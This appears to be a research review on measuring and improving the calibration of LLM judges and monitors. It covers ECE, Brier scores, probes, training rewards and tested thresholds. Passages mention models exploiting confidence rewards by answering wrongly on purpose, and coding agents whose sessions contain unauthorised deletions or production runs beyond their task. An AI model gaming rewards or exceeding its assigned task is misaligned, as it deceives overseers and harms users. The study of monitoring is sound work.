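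Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that a model can report human vote shares exactly and still appear poorly calibrated when scored against majority labels. They used a dataset in which 100 people had judged, for each pair of sentences, whether the second follows from the first. An "oracle" that reports the exact vote shares always picks the majority answer, so its accuracy is 100%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier with 74% accuracy. The oracle did worse because it gives a probability of 0.6 to an answer with 60% of the votes, while the majority label counts that answer as right every time.

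Baan and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't measure calibration against majority labels when people disagree. But the problem goes away if the label matches what the judge is meant to predict. An oracle that outputs the true distribution of human votes would have no calibration error beyond sampling noise if it were scored against the vote of one randomly chosen rater.

### Accuracy, agreement and ranking

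A judge that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though far from accurate. If it were right 95% of the time but always reported 0.6, it would be accurate but badly calibrated.

Researchers also use the word "calibration" for agreement with people. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do legal research, includes a "judge calibration" study in which three attorneys and three candidate judges marked 341 rubric items. The judges' agreement with the attorneys' majority was between 0.708 and 0.726 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The attorneys scored 0.644. This is good evidence that the judges apply the rubric much as lawyers do. But the study compares verdicts, not probabilities, so it can't show whether a judge is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

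"Calibration" has a third sense, which concerns ranking. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) calls a model calibrated "in the discriminatory sense" if its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. At 0.5, ranking verdicts by confidence separates right from wrong no better than chance.

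A judge can rank its verdicts well without being calibrated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the probabilities in the same order. Such a rescaling could change every 0.9 to 0.99 and every 0.6 to 0.95. Good ranking is enough for a team that rechecks the 100 least confident verdicts, but a team that accepts every verdict above 0.9 and expects at most 10% of them to be wrong needs calibration.

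### Measuring the error

To compute ECE, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and average the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of verdicts, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that verdict i is right, and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

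Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 0.9 confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 55 are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.15 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so the ECE is 0.10. The average squared error is 0.21 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, so the Brier score is 0.23. The table compares this judge with two others that give the same verdicts with different probabilities.

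| Reported probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.6, as given | 0.10 | 0.2300 | 0.61 |
| 0.65 for every verdict | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.55, relabelled | 0 | 0.2175 | 0.61 |

Always guessing 0.65, the judge's overall accuracy, gives a perfect ECE but doesn't help in deciding which verdicts to recheck. The relabelled judge has the same ECE, although its probabilities do separate stronger verdicts from weaker ones. So a low ECE is no evidence that a judge's confidence is useful, and selecting judges by ECE alone could yield one that reports the same number every time.

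The Brier score does put the relabelled judge first. It also puts the constant guess slightly ahead of the original judge, and the reason becomes clear when the score is split into three parts:

0.2300 = 0.0125 + 0.2275 − 0.0100

The first part, 0.0125, is the penalty for miscalibration, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second, 0.2275, is the score of the constant guess. The third, 0.0100, is subtracted because the judge separates verdicts that are right 75% of the time from verdicts that are right 55% of the time. The original judge's overconfidence adds more to its score than this separation subtracts.

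The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability that its verdict is right. If that probability is q and the judge reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. No judge can get an expected score below the second term, which is 0.25 for a pair that splits raters 50/50 and 0.16 for an 80/20 pair, when the label is one random rater's vote. Brier scores from datasets with different amounts of disagreement are therefore not comparable.

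ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 75 verdicts are right in each group, so the judge is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6. With separate bins, the ECE is 0.15. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, and the ECE is 0. Narrower bins avoid this cancellation but contain fewer verdicts, which makes the estimates noisier. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) describes this trade-off as intrinsic to binning.

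The Kuiper statistic avoids bins by keeping a running total. Researchers sort the verdicts from lowest to highest confidence and compute

Cₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (yⱼ − pⱼ) · wⱼ, with C₀ = 0

Kuiper = max Cₖ − min Cₖ

The weights wⱼ are all 1 in the basic version. With tied verdicts counted together, the original judge's running total is −0.025 after the 0.6 verdicts and −0.10 after the 0.9 verdicts, so the statistic is 0.10. In the example with 75 right in each group, the total rises to 0.075 and then returns to 0, so the statistic is 0.075 and detects the error that the wide bin hid. But the constant guess of 0.65 also gets a perfect 0, so the Kuiper statistic doesn't replace a Brier score or AUROC.

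The choice between ECE and Kuiper may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) finds that different metrics mostly agree on which methods of correcting probabilities work best. However, it also reports that, in tests on synthetic data, cumulative measures like Kuiper could distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated classifiers as the sample grew, and ECE could not.

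### J1 judges and their untrained counterparts

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues at Meta, December 2025) measured how judge training affects calibration by comparing the J1 judges with the same Llama and Qwen models without judge training. It used four datasets: PPE Correctness, with about 12,700 pairs of answers to problems that can be checked; PPE Preference, with about 10,200 pairs on which people had voted; JudgeBench; and RewardBench. For stated confidence, the judge gave a number from 0 to 100 with its verdict. For vote-based confidence, it judged each pair ten times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority.

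Each cell below gives the ECE without judge training, then with J1 training.

| Dataset and type of confidence | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE Correctness, stated | 0.174 → 0.213 | 0.131 → 0.074 | 0.108 → 0.105 |
| PPE Preference, stated | 0.166 → 0.188 | 0.121 → 0.120 | 0.194 → 0.195 |
| JudgeBench, stated | 0.188 → 0.263 | 0.145 → 0.155 | 0.107 → 0.113 |
| RewardBench, stated | 0.038 → 0.007 | 0.045 → 0.078 | 0.027 → 0.043 |
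| PPE Correctness, votes | 0.154 → 0.261 | 0.202 → 0.128 | 0.137 → 0.109 |
| PPE Preference, votes | 0.143 → 0.310 | 0.223 → 0.197 | 0.065 → 0.069 |
| JudgeBench, votes | 0.171 → 0.259 | 0.224 → 0.182 | 0.198 → 0.105 |
| RewardBench, votes | 0.059 → 0.075 | 0.041 → 0.031 | 0.035 → 0.249 |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the trained and untrained versions have similar calibration despite different accuracy. The averages support this for stated confidence: expected calibration error was 0.12 before training and 0.13 after. On RewardBench, J1 training raised Llama 70B's accuracy from 89% to 94% but made its stated confidence less well calibrated.

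The result isn't surprising, because J1's reward takes no account of confidence.

"Similar" fits the vote-based results less well. The 70B judge improved on all four datasets, and its average ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.13. The 8B judge got worse on all four, and its average rose from 0.13 to 0.23. Reinforcement learning may have made the small judge's runs more alike, so that its ten votes agree on a wrong verdict as easily as on a right one, but this wouldn't explain why the larger judge improved.

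The largest change in the table is J1-Qwen's on RewardBench. It was right on 94% of pairs when it judged each pair once. If its majority verdicts were about as accurate, overconfidence can account for at most 0.06 of its ECE of 0.249. The rest must be underconfidence, meaning the ten runs often split even when the majority was right.

The clearest success is Llama 70B on PPE Correctness, where its stated-confidence ECE fell from 0.131 to 0.074 and its average accuracy across the dataset's five benchmarks rose from 65% to 73%. The 8B judge's accuracy also rose, from 56% to 60%, but its ECE got worse.

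All the trained judges in this comparison were produced by reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to judges trained by supervised fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on other tasks and found that the quality of their confidence scores could change substantially after one pass through the training data.

### The same judge on easy and hard pairs

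J1-Llama-8B has both the best stated-confidence ECE in the table, 0.007 on RewardBench, and the worst, 0.263 on JudgeBench. Its accuracy was 84% on RewardBench and 55% on JudgeBench. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so its average confidence was about 84% on RewardBench and at most 81% on JudgeBench. If it was close to that maximum, as the general overconfidence on JudgeBench suggests, its confidence fell by about 3 points while its accuracy fell by 29, and its confidence on RewardBench happened to match its accuracy there.

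This fits a wider pattern called the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in a preregistered study, with the analysis plan published in advance. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions and underconfident on easy science questions, probably because confidence responds only partly to difficulty. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34%, but their chance of being right was about 10%.

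In one test that resembled judging, the models read answers that someone else had supplied, about half of them deliberately false, and stated how likely each was to be correct. They were overconfident on this test too.

Calling a judge calibrated therefore makes little sense without saying on which inputs. Afrin and Shihab describe calibration as a property of a judge on a particular distribution of inputs, not of the judge itself. A developer who tests stated confidence on an easy benchmark may approve a judge that is badly overconfident on close comparisons, where its confidence would be most useful. As a remedy, Radharapu and colleagues propose a linear probe that reads confidence from the judge's internal activations. The probe did well on JudgeBench but had the opposite weakness on RewardBench, where it was too cautious.

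### Prompted judges and frontier models

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of 14 prompted judges on JudgeBench. Qwen3-235B was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and 77% accuracy. The ECE was 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.26 for GPT-4.1 and 0.39 for GPT-4o, which was right on 50% of the pairs.

The figures for the weakest judges probably exaggerate their overconfidence. Llama-3.3-70B scored 42% and Mistral-Nemo 20%, both worse than guessing. As with Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same benchmark, this suggests badly formatted outputs or a requirement to pick the right answer in both orders. Radharapu and colleagues got 64% accuracy and an ECE of 0.145 there from a 70B Llama model. If a judge states its confidence in one verdict, but researchers count that verdict as right only when a second one agrees,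 the judge will look overconfident even if its probabilities are accurate.

Newer judges still make confident mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each allowed label and no text, with OpenAI's GPT-6 and 15 other judges. GPT-6 was 1.7 points more accurate than JEV over 4,850 judgements, but 25% to 41% of its wrong verdicts on pairs had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 12% to 21% of JEV's. These shares don't quite measure calibration, because a judge that rarely reports such high confidence will make few mistakes at that level. But JEV was right on 94.7% of the items where its confidence was at least 0.9, which is about what a calibrated judge would achieve.

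JEV's confidence was less informative when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, with an AUROC of 0.76 on those pairs compared with 0.84 when the styles matched. On long prose with no reference answer, every language-model judge in the test performed close to chance but was still confident.

Other recent measurements concern models' confidence in their own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some asked for details that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

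| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25%. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest Google models tested, so newer models aren't necessarily well calibrated.

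These results show that the best frontier models can state useful probabilities, but not that they do so when judging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the few models with published figures for both kinds of task. Afrin and Shihab had it estimate the probability that each of 320 answers from a small model was correct. Its Brier score was 0.232, better than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 0.5 every time. The open judges in that study did worse than 0.25 on average. Four with 7 to 9 billion weights averaged 0.299, and eight with 1 to 7 billion averaged 0.414. Some of the error may come from the labels, since Afrin and Shihab graded two of the eight tasks mostly by how many words an answer shared with a reference.

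Model developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Scores on a severity scale

Many judges give a score instead of a probability. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models as monitors of AI coding agents. Each monitor read 2,904 records of coding sessions into which an editing model had inserted a failure, such as a leaked password or an unauthorised deletion. The monitor rated each failure from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

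ECE doesn't apply directly to severity scores, because a severity of 8 doesn't predict that anything will happen 80% of the time. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, instead uses Spearman correlation to measure how well a judge ranks sessions, which it calls relative calibration. It uses mean absolute error to measure how far the scores are from the reference scores, which it calls absolute calibration. A judge that scores every failure three points too low can have a perfect Spearman correlation. But if people review only sessions that score 8 or more, they will miss all of these failures, because even a 10 becomes a 7.

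Two of Apollo's cases show how much the scores can differ. In one, an agent assigned to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline and made changes that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design, and the reference score was 2. GPT-5.5 gave both cases a 7, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave both a 2. With an alert threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would have raised a false alarm over the token, and Sonnet 4.6 would have missed the pipeline run.

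Over the whole dataset, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the sessions best, with a correlation of 0.90. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error of any single model, at 0.90 points. These errors are measured against reference scores that also came from language models, in a longer process with access to the details of each inserted failure. Apollo's staff agreed with those scores in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand, but a bias shared by the judges and the reference process could still make the judges look better calibrated than they are.

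A severity judge can also report probabilities that researchers can check in the usual way, such as the chance that a failure deserves a 7 or more. If the judge is calibrated, about 30% of the sessions where it reports 0.3 should have a reference score of at least 7.

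## Ways to make a judge's probabilities reliable

Developers can correct a judge's probabilities after it gives them, read better ones from its internal activations, or train it to produce reliable ones. They can also leave the probabilities as they are and use tests to set a minimum confidence for accepting a verdict. All four methods need items with reference labels. The table lists how many labels the main experiments used and what else each method requires.

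| Method | Labels | Access to the judge | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaling | 16 to about 1,000 | Any probability it outputs | Almost none |
| Linear probe | 4,000 | Internal activations | Almost none per verdict |
| Training with a proper scoring rule | 50,000 | Weights | A full training run |
| Tested threshold | 500 | Any confidence score | Often several runs per verdict, plus people to judge the rest |

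### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling corrects every probability with a single number, T. It converts a probability s to log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), divides by T and converts the result back:

g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

Here σ is the logistic function. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away from 0.5. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled verdicts. Log loss is a proper scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily.

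The judge in the earlier example is right on 75% of the verdicts it gives with 0.9 confidence and on 55% of those it gives with 0.6. Setting T = 2 changes its 0.9 to 0.75 and its 0.6 to 0.55, so a single value of T corrects both groups, though it rarely fits a real judge this well.

Temperature scaling always leaves 0.5 unchanged, which is a problem for a judge that is too generous. Suppose a judge scores single answers, and half of the answers it gives a 0.75 chance of being correct are correct, as are a quarter of those it gives 0.5. No value of T can fix this. Platt scaling adds a shift, b, and replaces the division with a multiplier, a:

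g(s) = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

With a = 1 and b = −1.1, 0.75 becomes 0.5 and 0.5 becomes 0.25, as required.

The extra parameter makes Platt scaling more likely to fit badly when there are few labels. When Afrin and Shihab fitted it to 24 labelled answers at a time, a fifth of the fits gave every answer nearly the same probability. They attribute this to samples in which almost all or almost none of the answers were correct.

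Neither method can make a judge better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, since both keep the verdicts in the same order of confidence (or, if a is 0, erase the order). Developers have also looked for corrections that need no labels. Li and colleagues, in their study of automated raters at Google, tested two on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. Contextual calibration gives the judge a meaningless input, such as "N/A", and corrects for whichever verdict it then favours. Batch calibration corrects for the judge's average preference for one verdict over a batch of real inputs. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the judge's token probabilities from 0.129 to 0.083. Batch calibration lowered it only to 0.126, and contextual calibration raised it to 0.160. This is probably because both label-free methods correct for a preference for A or B, and a judge can be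 equally overconfident about each.

### Reading confidence from activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token of text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a confidence score. The activations may hold information about a verdict's reliability that the judge's stated confidence leaves out.

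Radharapu and colleagues built a probe for each judge. They ran the judge on 4,000 labelled pairs, half with answer keys and half with human votes, and prompted it to write out any doubts before its verdict. They saved the activations from a middle layer at the last token, then fitted the probe's weights to minimise the Brier score, leaving the judge's own weights unchanged. They clipped the probe's outputs to between 0 and 1. Once fitted, a probe needs only one run of the judge, whereas vote-based confidence took ten.

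The table shows the ECE of three J1 dedicated judges, first for stated confidence and then for the probe. The probe was trained on pairs from the two PPE datasets, so JudgeBench and RewardBench test it on new data.

| Dataset | J1-Llama-8B | J1-Llama-70B | J1-Qwen-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE Correctness | 0.213 → 0.069 | 0.074 → 0.018 | 0.105 → 0.039 |
| PPE Preference | 0.188 → 0.066 | 0.120 → 0.039 | 0.195 → 0.072 |
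| JudgeBench | 0.263 → 0.135 | 0.155 → 0.074 | 0.113 → 0.048 |
| RewardBench | 0.007 → 0.190 | 0.078 → 0.140 | 0.043 → 0.128 |

The probe reduced the error by about half or more on three datasets but increased it on RewardBench, the easiest of the four. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe is conservative, which they consider an advantage in fields such as medicine, where confident mistakes are harmful. But the probe may also have failed to adjust its confidence to an easier dataset. J1-Llama-8B was right on about 60% of pairs like those the probe learned from, and on 84% of RewardBench. If underconfidence accounts for the whole error of 0.190 on RewardBench, the probe's average confidence there was about 65%, close to the 60% that suited its training data.

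On JudgeBench, the probe raised AUROC (the chance that a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one) from 0.535 to 0.554 for J1-Llama-8B, from 0.620 to 0.632 for J1-Llama-70B and from 0.689 to 0.691 for J1-Qwen-32B. These gains are tiny next to the drop in ECE. Most of the improvement on hard pairs must therefore come from lowering confidence on all verdicts, which temperature scaling can also do. The probe also learned from 4,000 labels, while the stated and vote-based confidence it beat used none. A fairer test would rescale the stated confidence with the same labels. Without it, it's unclear how much the activations add.

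Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did give both sides the same labels, though they tested a more elaborate method than a probe. Their company, FuturixAI, trained a readout head on a 27B Qwen model to turn its last activations into probabilities for a list of options. They averaged the probabilities over both orders of the options and then applied Platt scaling. With equal labels, this judge's probabilities were better than the same Qwen model's token probabilities on three of four benchmarks, and about 100 labels were enough to reach its best quality. This suggests that activations can hold more information than the output shows, but the head was trained extensively to make decisions, which an ordinary probe isn't. The judge was still overconfident on hard maths problems, where it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct and 17% were.

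A probe works only if developers can see the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models. Each judge also needs its own probe, and probably a new one after any further training.

### Training the judge to report honest probabilities

Where J1's reward ignores confidence, Li and colleagues trained judges to write a probability p that B is the better answer, with the reward

R = 1 − (p − y)²

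where y is 1 if the label prefers B and 0 if it prefers A. An output with no readable probability gets 0. Since this is 1 minus the Brier score, the reward inherits that score's honesty.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer B, and the label comes from one rater chosen at random. The judge's expected reward is

0.7 · [1 − (p − 1)²] + 0.3 · [1 − p²] = 0.79 − (p − 0.7)²

which is highest at p = 0.7. An honest judge earns 0.79 on average, one that hedges at 0.5 earns 0.75, and one that claims certainty earns 0.70. The squaring is essential. With the plainer reward 1 − |p − y|, the expected value would be 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1, so training would teach the judge to exaggerate.

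Although no single label in this example has the value 0.7, the judge can learn to report 0.7 because B wins about 70% of the time across many similar pairs. A developer who can afford 50,000 labels can therefore collect several opinions on each pair or one opinion on each of many more pairs. Li and colleagues tried both. They collected ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the judge to write the share of labels that favored B. They also collected one label for each of 50,000 prompts and used reinforcement learning (RL) with the Brier reward.

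The table compares the results on 1,000 held-out prompts with ten labels each. "Error in share" is the mean squared difference between the judge's probability and the share of the ten labels that preferred B.

| Judge and method | Error in share | Agreement with majority | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, token probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Gemma, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
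| Gemma, SFT on 5,000 × 10 | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Gemma, RL on 50,000 × 1 | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, token probabilities | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Qwen, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Qwen, SFT on 5,000 × 10 | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Qwen, RL on 50,000 × 1 | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.110 |

Using one opinion on each of many prompts worked better on every measure. The two recipes also differ in training method, so Li and colleagues also trained Qwen on the 5,000 prompts with RL. It did worse than with 50,000 prompts, so the variety of prompts explains at least part of the advantage. RL also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. When they simply stated a confidence, Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders on 73% of pairs and Qwen on 50%. With RL, these figures rose to 89% and 90%.

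On Gemma, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than RL (0.083 against 0.088) and used a fraction of the compute. RL had the better Brier score because its verdicts matched the majority more often, an improvement that rescaling can't produce. A team that only wants to know how far to trust its existing judge could reasonably use temperature scaling alone. On Qwen, RL did better on both measures.

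Li and colleagues trained the judges to predict the share of labels preferring B, but computed ECE and Brier scores against the majority label, leaving out ties. So even these scores don't quite measure what the judges learned. The same mismatch made Baan and colleagues' oracle look badly calibrated. The error in the predicted share doesn't have this problem, and RL had the lowest error on both models.

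A larger concern is that all the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair as a randomly chosen persona. Six personas were specialists, such as a safety advocate, a "champion of concision" and an arts critic. The seventh was an everyday user, with four times the weight of each of the others. The training therefore calibrated the judges to one model playing seven personas, and it is unclear how well these reproduce human disagreement.

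Two smaller tests did use human judgements. On PandaLM's test set, where three people labelled each item, the RL-trained Gemma matched the majority 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4. Both scored 0.62 on F1, which gives equal weight to A, B and ties. Neither figure measures how reliable the probabilities are. The second test compared two versions of Gemma on 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena. People had preferred the older version 43% of the time, and the most accurate trained judge estimated 37%. This is the closest the study comes to checking that judge's probabilities against human votes.

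A developer may also want to reward the right verdict and an honest probability together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such reward, from Damani and colleagues at MIT. The model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right and it states that probability, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by trying to answer correctly.

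With log loss as the penalty instead, the honest answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while the deliberately wrong one would still earn 0. Training could then push the model towards answers it knows to be bad. A judge that must choose between A and B can exploit this less easily, because it can't be sure of being wrong unless it knows which answer is right. But a judge that may also call a tie could make sure it is wrong by calling ties on pairs where a tie is never correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows on practical datasets that models exploit some rewards that combine correctness with confidence.

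### Accepting only verdicts above a tested threshold

Accepting verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, and giving the rest to people, keeps errors to 10% only if the judge is calibrated. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, find the threshold by testing instead:

1. Collect human verdicts on a few hundred comparisons, and the judge's verdict and confidence for each.
2. Set a threshold close to 1, and count how many of the judge's verdicts reach it and how many of those disagree with the human ones.
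3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given this count, meaning that an even higher rate would produce so few errors less than 10% of the time.
4. If that rate is at most 10%, lower the threshold a little and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose 100 verdicts reach the threshold and 5 of them are wrong. The highest plausible error rate is 9.1%, which is below the 10% limit, so the threshold passes. With 6 wrong, it is 10.3% and the threshold fails, even though the observed error rate is only 6%. Because of this safety margin, the chosen threshold has at least a 90% probability of keeping the true error rate among accepted verdicts to 10% or less, as long as new comparisons come from the same source as the labelled ones.

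Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries, with 500 human labels, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random samples. The target was 90% agreement. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 met the target in 42% of runs. Choosing the threshold that gave under 10% errors in the labelled sample, with no safety margin, met it in 48%. The full method met it in 91% and accepted 56% of the comparisons. To save money, it started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and passed uncertain cases to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. Each model had its own tested threshold. GPT-4 judged fewer than half of the accepted comparisons.

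That left 44% of the comparisons for people. Some of this is unavoidable. If a judge is wrong on a share μ of items and the target error rate is α, even a confidence score that singled out wrong verdicts perfectly would have to reject a share of at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a general version of this limit. GPT-4 was wrong on about 21% of the summary pairs, so the minimum was about 12%. Most of the gap between 12% and 44% arises because the confidence scores rank the verdicts imperfectly, and some comes from the safety margin. Better calibration alone wouldn't close the gap, because the method accepts the same verdicts if rescaling their scores doesn't change their order.

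Jung and colleagues therefore tried to improve the confidence score. They prompted the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged its probabilities. On the summaries, this raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.731 to 0.755 and cut its ECE from 0.196 to 0.039. They call the method "simulated annotators", but a control experiment casts some doubt on the name. When the examples had random labels, AUROC rose only to 0.734, but ECE still fell to 0.079. So most of the fall in ECE came from averaging over varied prompts, while most of the gain in AUROC came from using real human preferences.

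The test also relies on errors becoming rarer as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found ranges where GPT-4's agreement with people fell as its confidence rose. A run of confident mistakes can make the search stop early and reject many acceptable verdicts. They trained a small network to rank verdicts using the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples, and it met agreement targets more often. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers another way to accept more verdicts, which is to evaluate uncertain cases in a second mode before handing them over. This keeps the guarantee but requires the judge's token probabilities.

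A tested threshold controls the average error rate, but the rate on one kind of item can still be much higher. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of a single threshold meant to keep question-answering errors to 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, the error rate for at least one group of questions exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. A judge whose accepted verdicts are 97% right on chat and 75% right on proofs could pass a test that requires 90% accuracy if the test is mostly chat, but fall below 90% for a team that uses it mostly for proofs.

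### Whether calibration carries over to new tasks

Labels are hardest to get for new tasks, so developers would like to fit a correction once and reuse it. Afrin and Shihab tested whether this works with temperature scaling, Platt scaling and several other corrections. They gave 13 judges answers from eight domains, including school maths, code, summaries and reading comprehension, and had them state the probability that each answer was correct. They then fitted each correction in one domain and applied it in another. They made 1,176 transfers in total, covering every judge and ordered pair of domains, plus a repeat with answers from a second generator.

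Afrin and Shihab prove that a correction isn't guaranteed to carry over to a new domain, even if answers are correct about equally often in both domains. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.25 to half of the answers and 0.75 to the other half, and these probabilities are exactly right in the original domain and in new domain A. In new domain B, 75% of the answers it scores at 0.25 are correct and 25% of those it scores at 0.75 are, perhaps because the wrong answers there are the polished ones. Half of the answers are correct in each of the three domains, so neither new domain has an accuracy gap with the original, but the calibration error is 0 in A and 0.5 in B.

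The judge's scores also look identical in A and B, so only labels would distinguish them. A second proof shows more generally that no method can guarantee calibration on a new domain from unlabelled data alone, unless it makes some assumption about how the domains are related. Suppose every answer in the new domain looks the same to the judge, and the share of correct answers is either 25% or 75%. Any method without labels from that domain must report the same number in both cases, and that number will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

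Developers can give more weight to labelled items that resemble the new domain, under the common assumption that the domains differ only in how frequent each input is. Afrin and Shihab showed that this weighting works on artificial data built to satisfy the assumption. It changed nothing on the real domains, because their texts had so little in common that there was almost nothing to reweight.

Labels from the new domain worked better. The table covers 448 transfers by the eight main judges. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the correction made the judge's Brier score worse.

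| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platt scaling, fitted in another domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling, 16 local labels | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in another domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in all seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Temperature scaling, 16 local labels | −0.171 | 0.09 |

Afrin and Shihab's main comparison is between temperature scaling fitted on 16 local labels, with a harm rate of 0.09, and Platt scaling fitted elsewhere, with a harm rate of 0.34. This mixes the effect of local labels with the effect of the method. Local labels cut the harm rate of Platt scaling from 0.34 to 0.12. For temperature scaling they cut it only from 0.13 to 0.09, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. A developer with no labels for a new task would do better to use a temperature fitted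 elsewhere than a Platt fit.

A correction also needs to do more than avoid making these judges worse. The best one lowered their average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from always reporting 0.5. Sixteen labels were enough to stop the judges from being badly overconfident, but not to make their probabilities informative.

Calibration corrections fitted in another domain may harm stronger judges more. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion weights, Platt scaling from another domain worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average score from 0.232 to 0.284, while using 16 labels from the new domain improved the average to about 0.180 and didn't worsen the score in any transfer. The Sonnet result is only suggestive because it comes from one commercial model on 320 answers.

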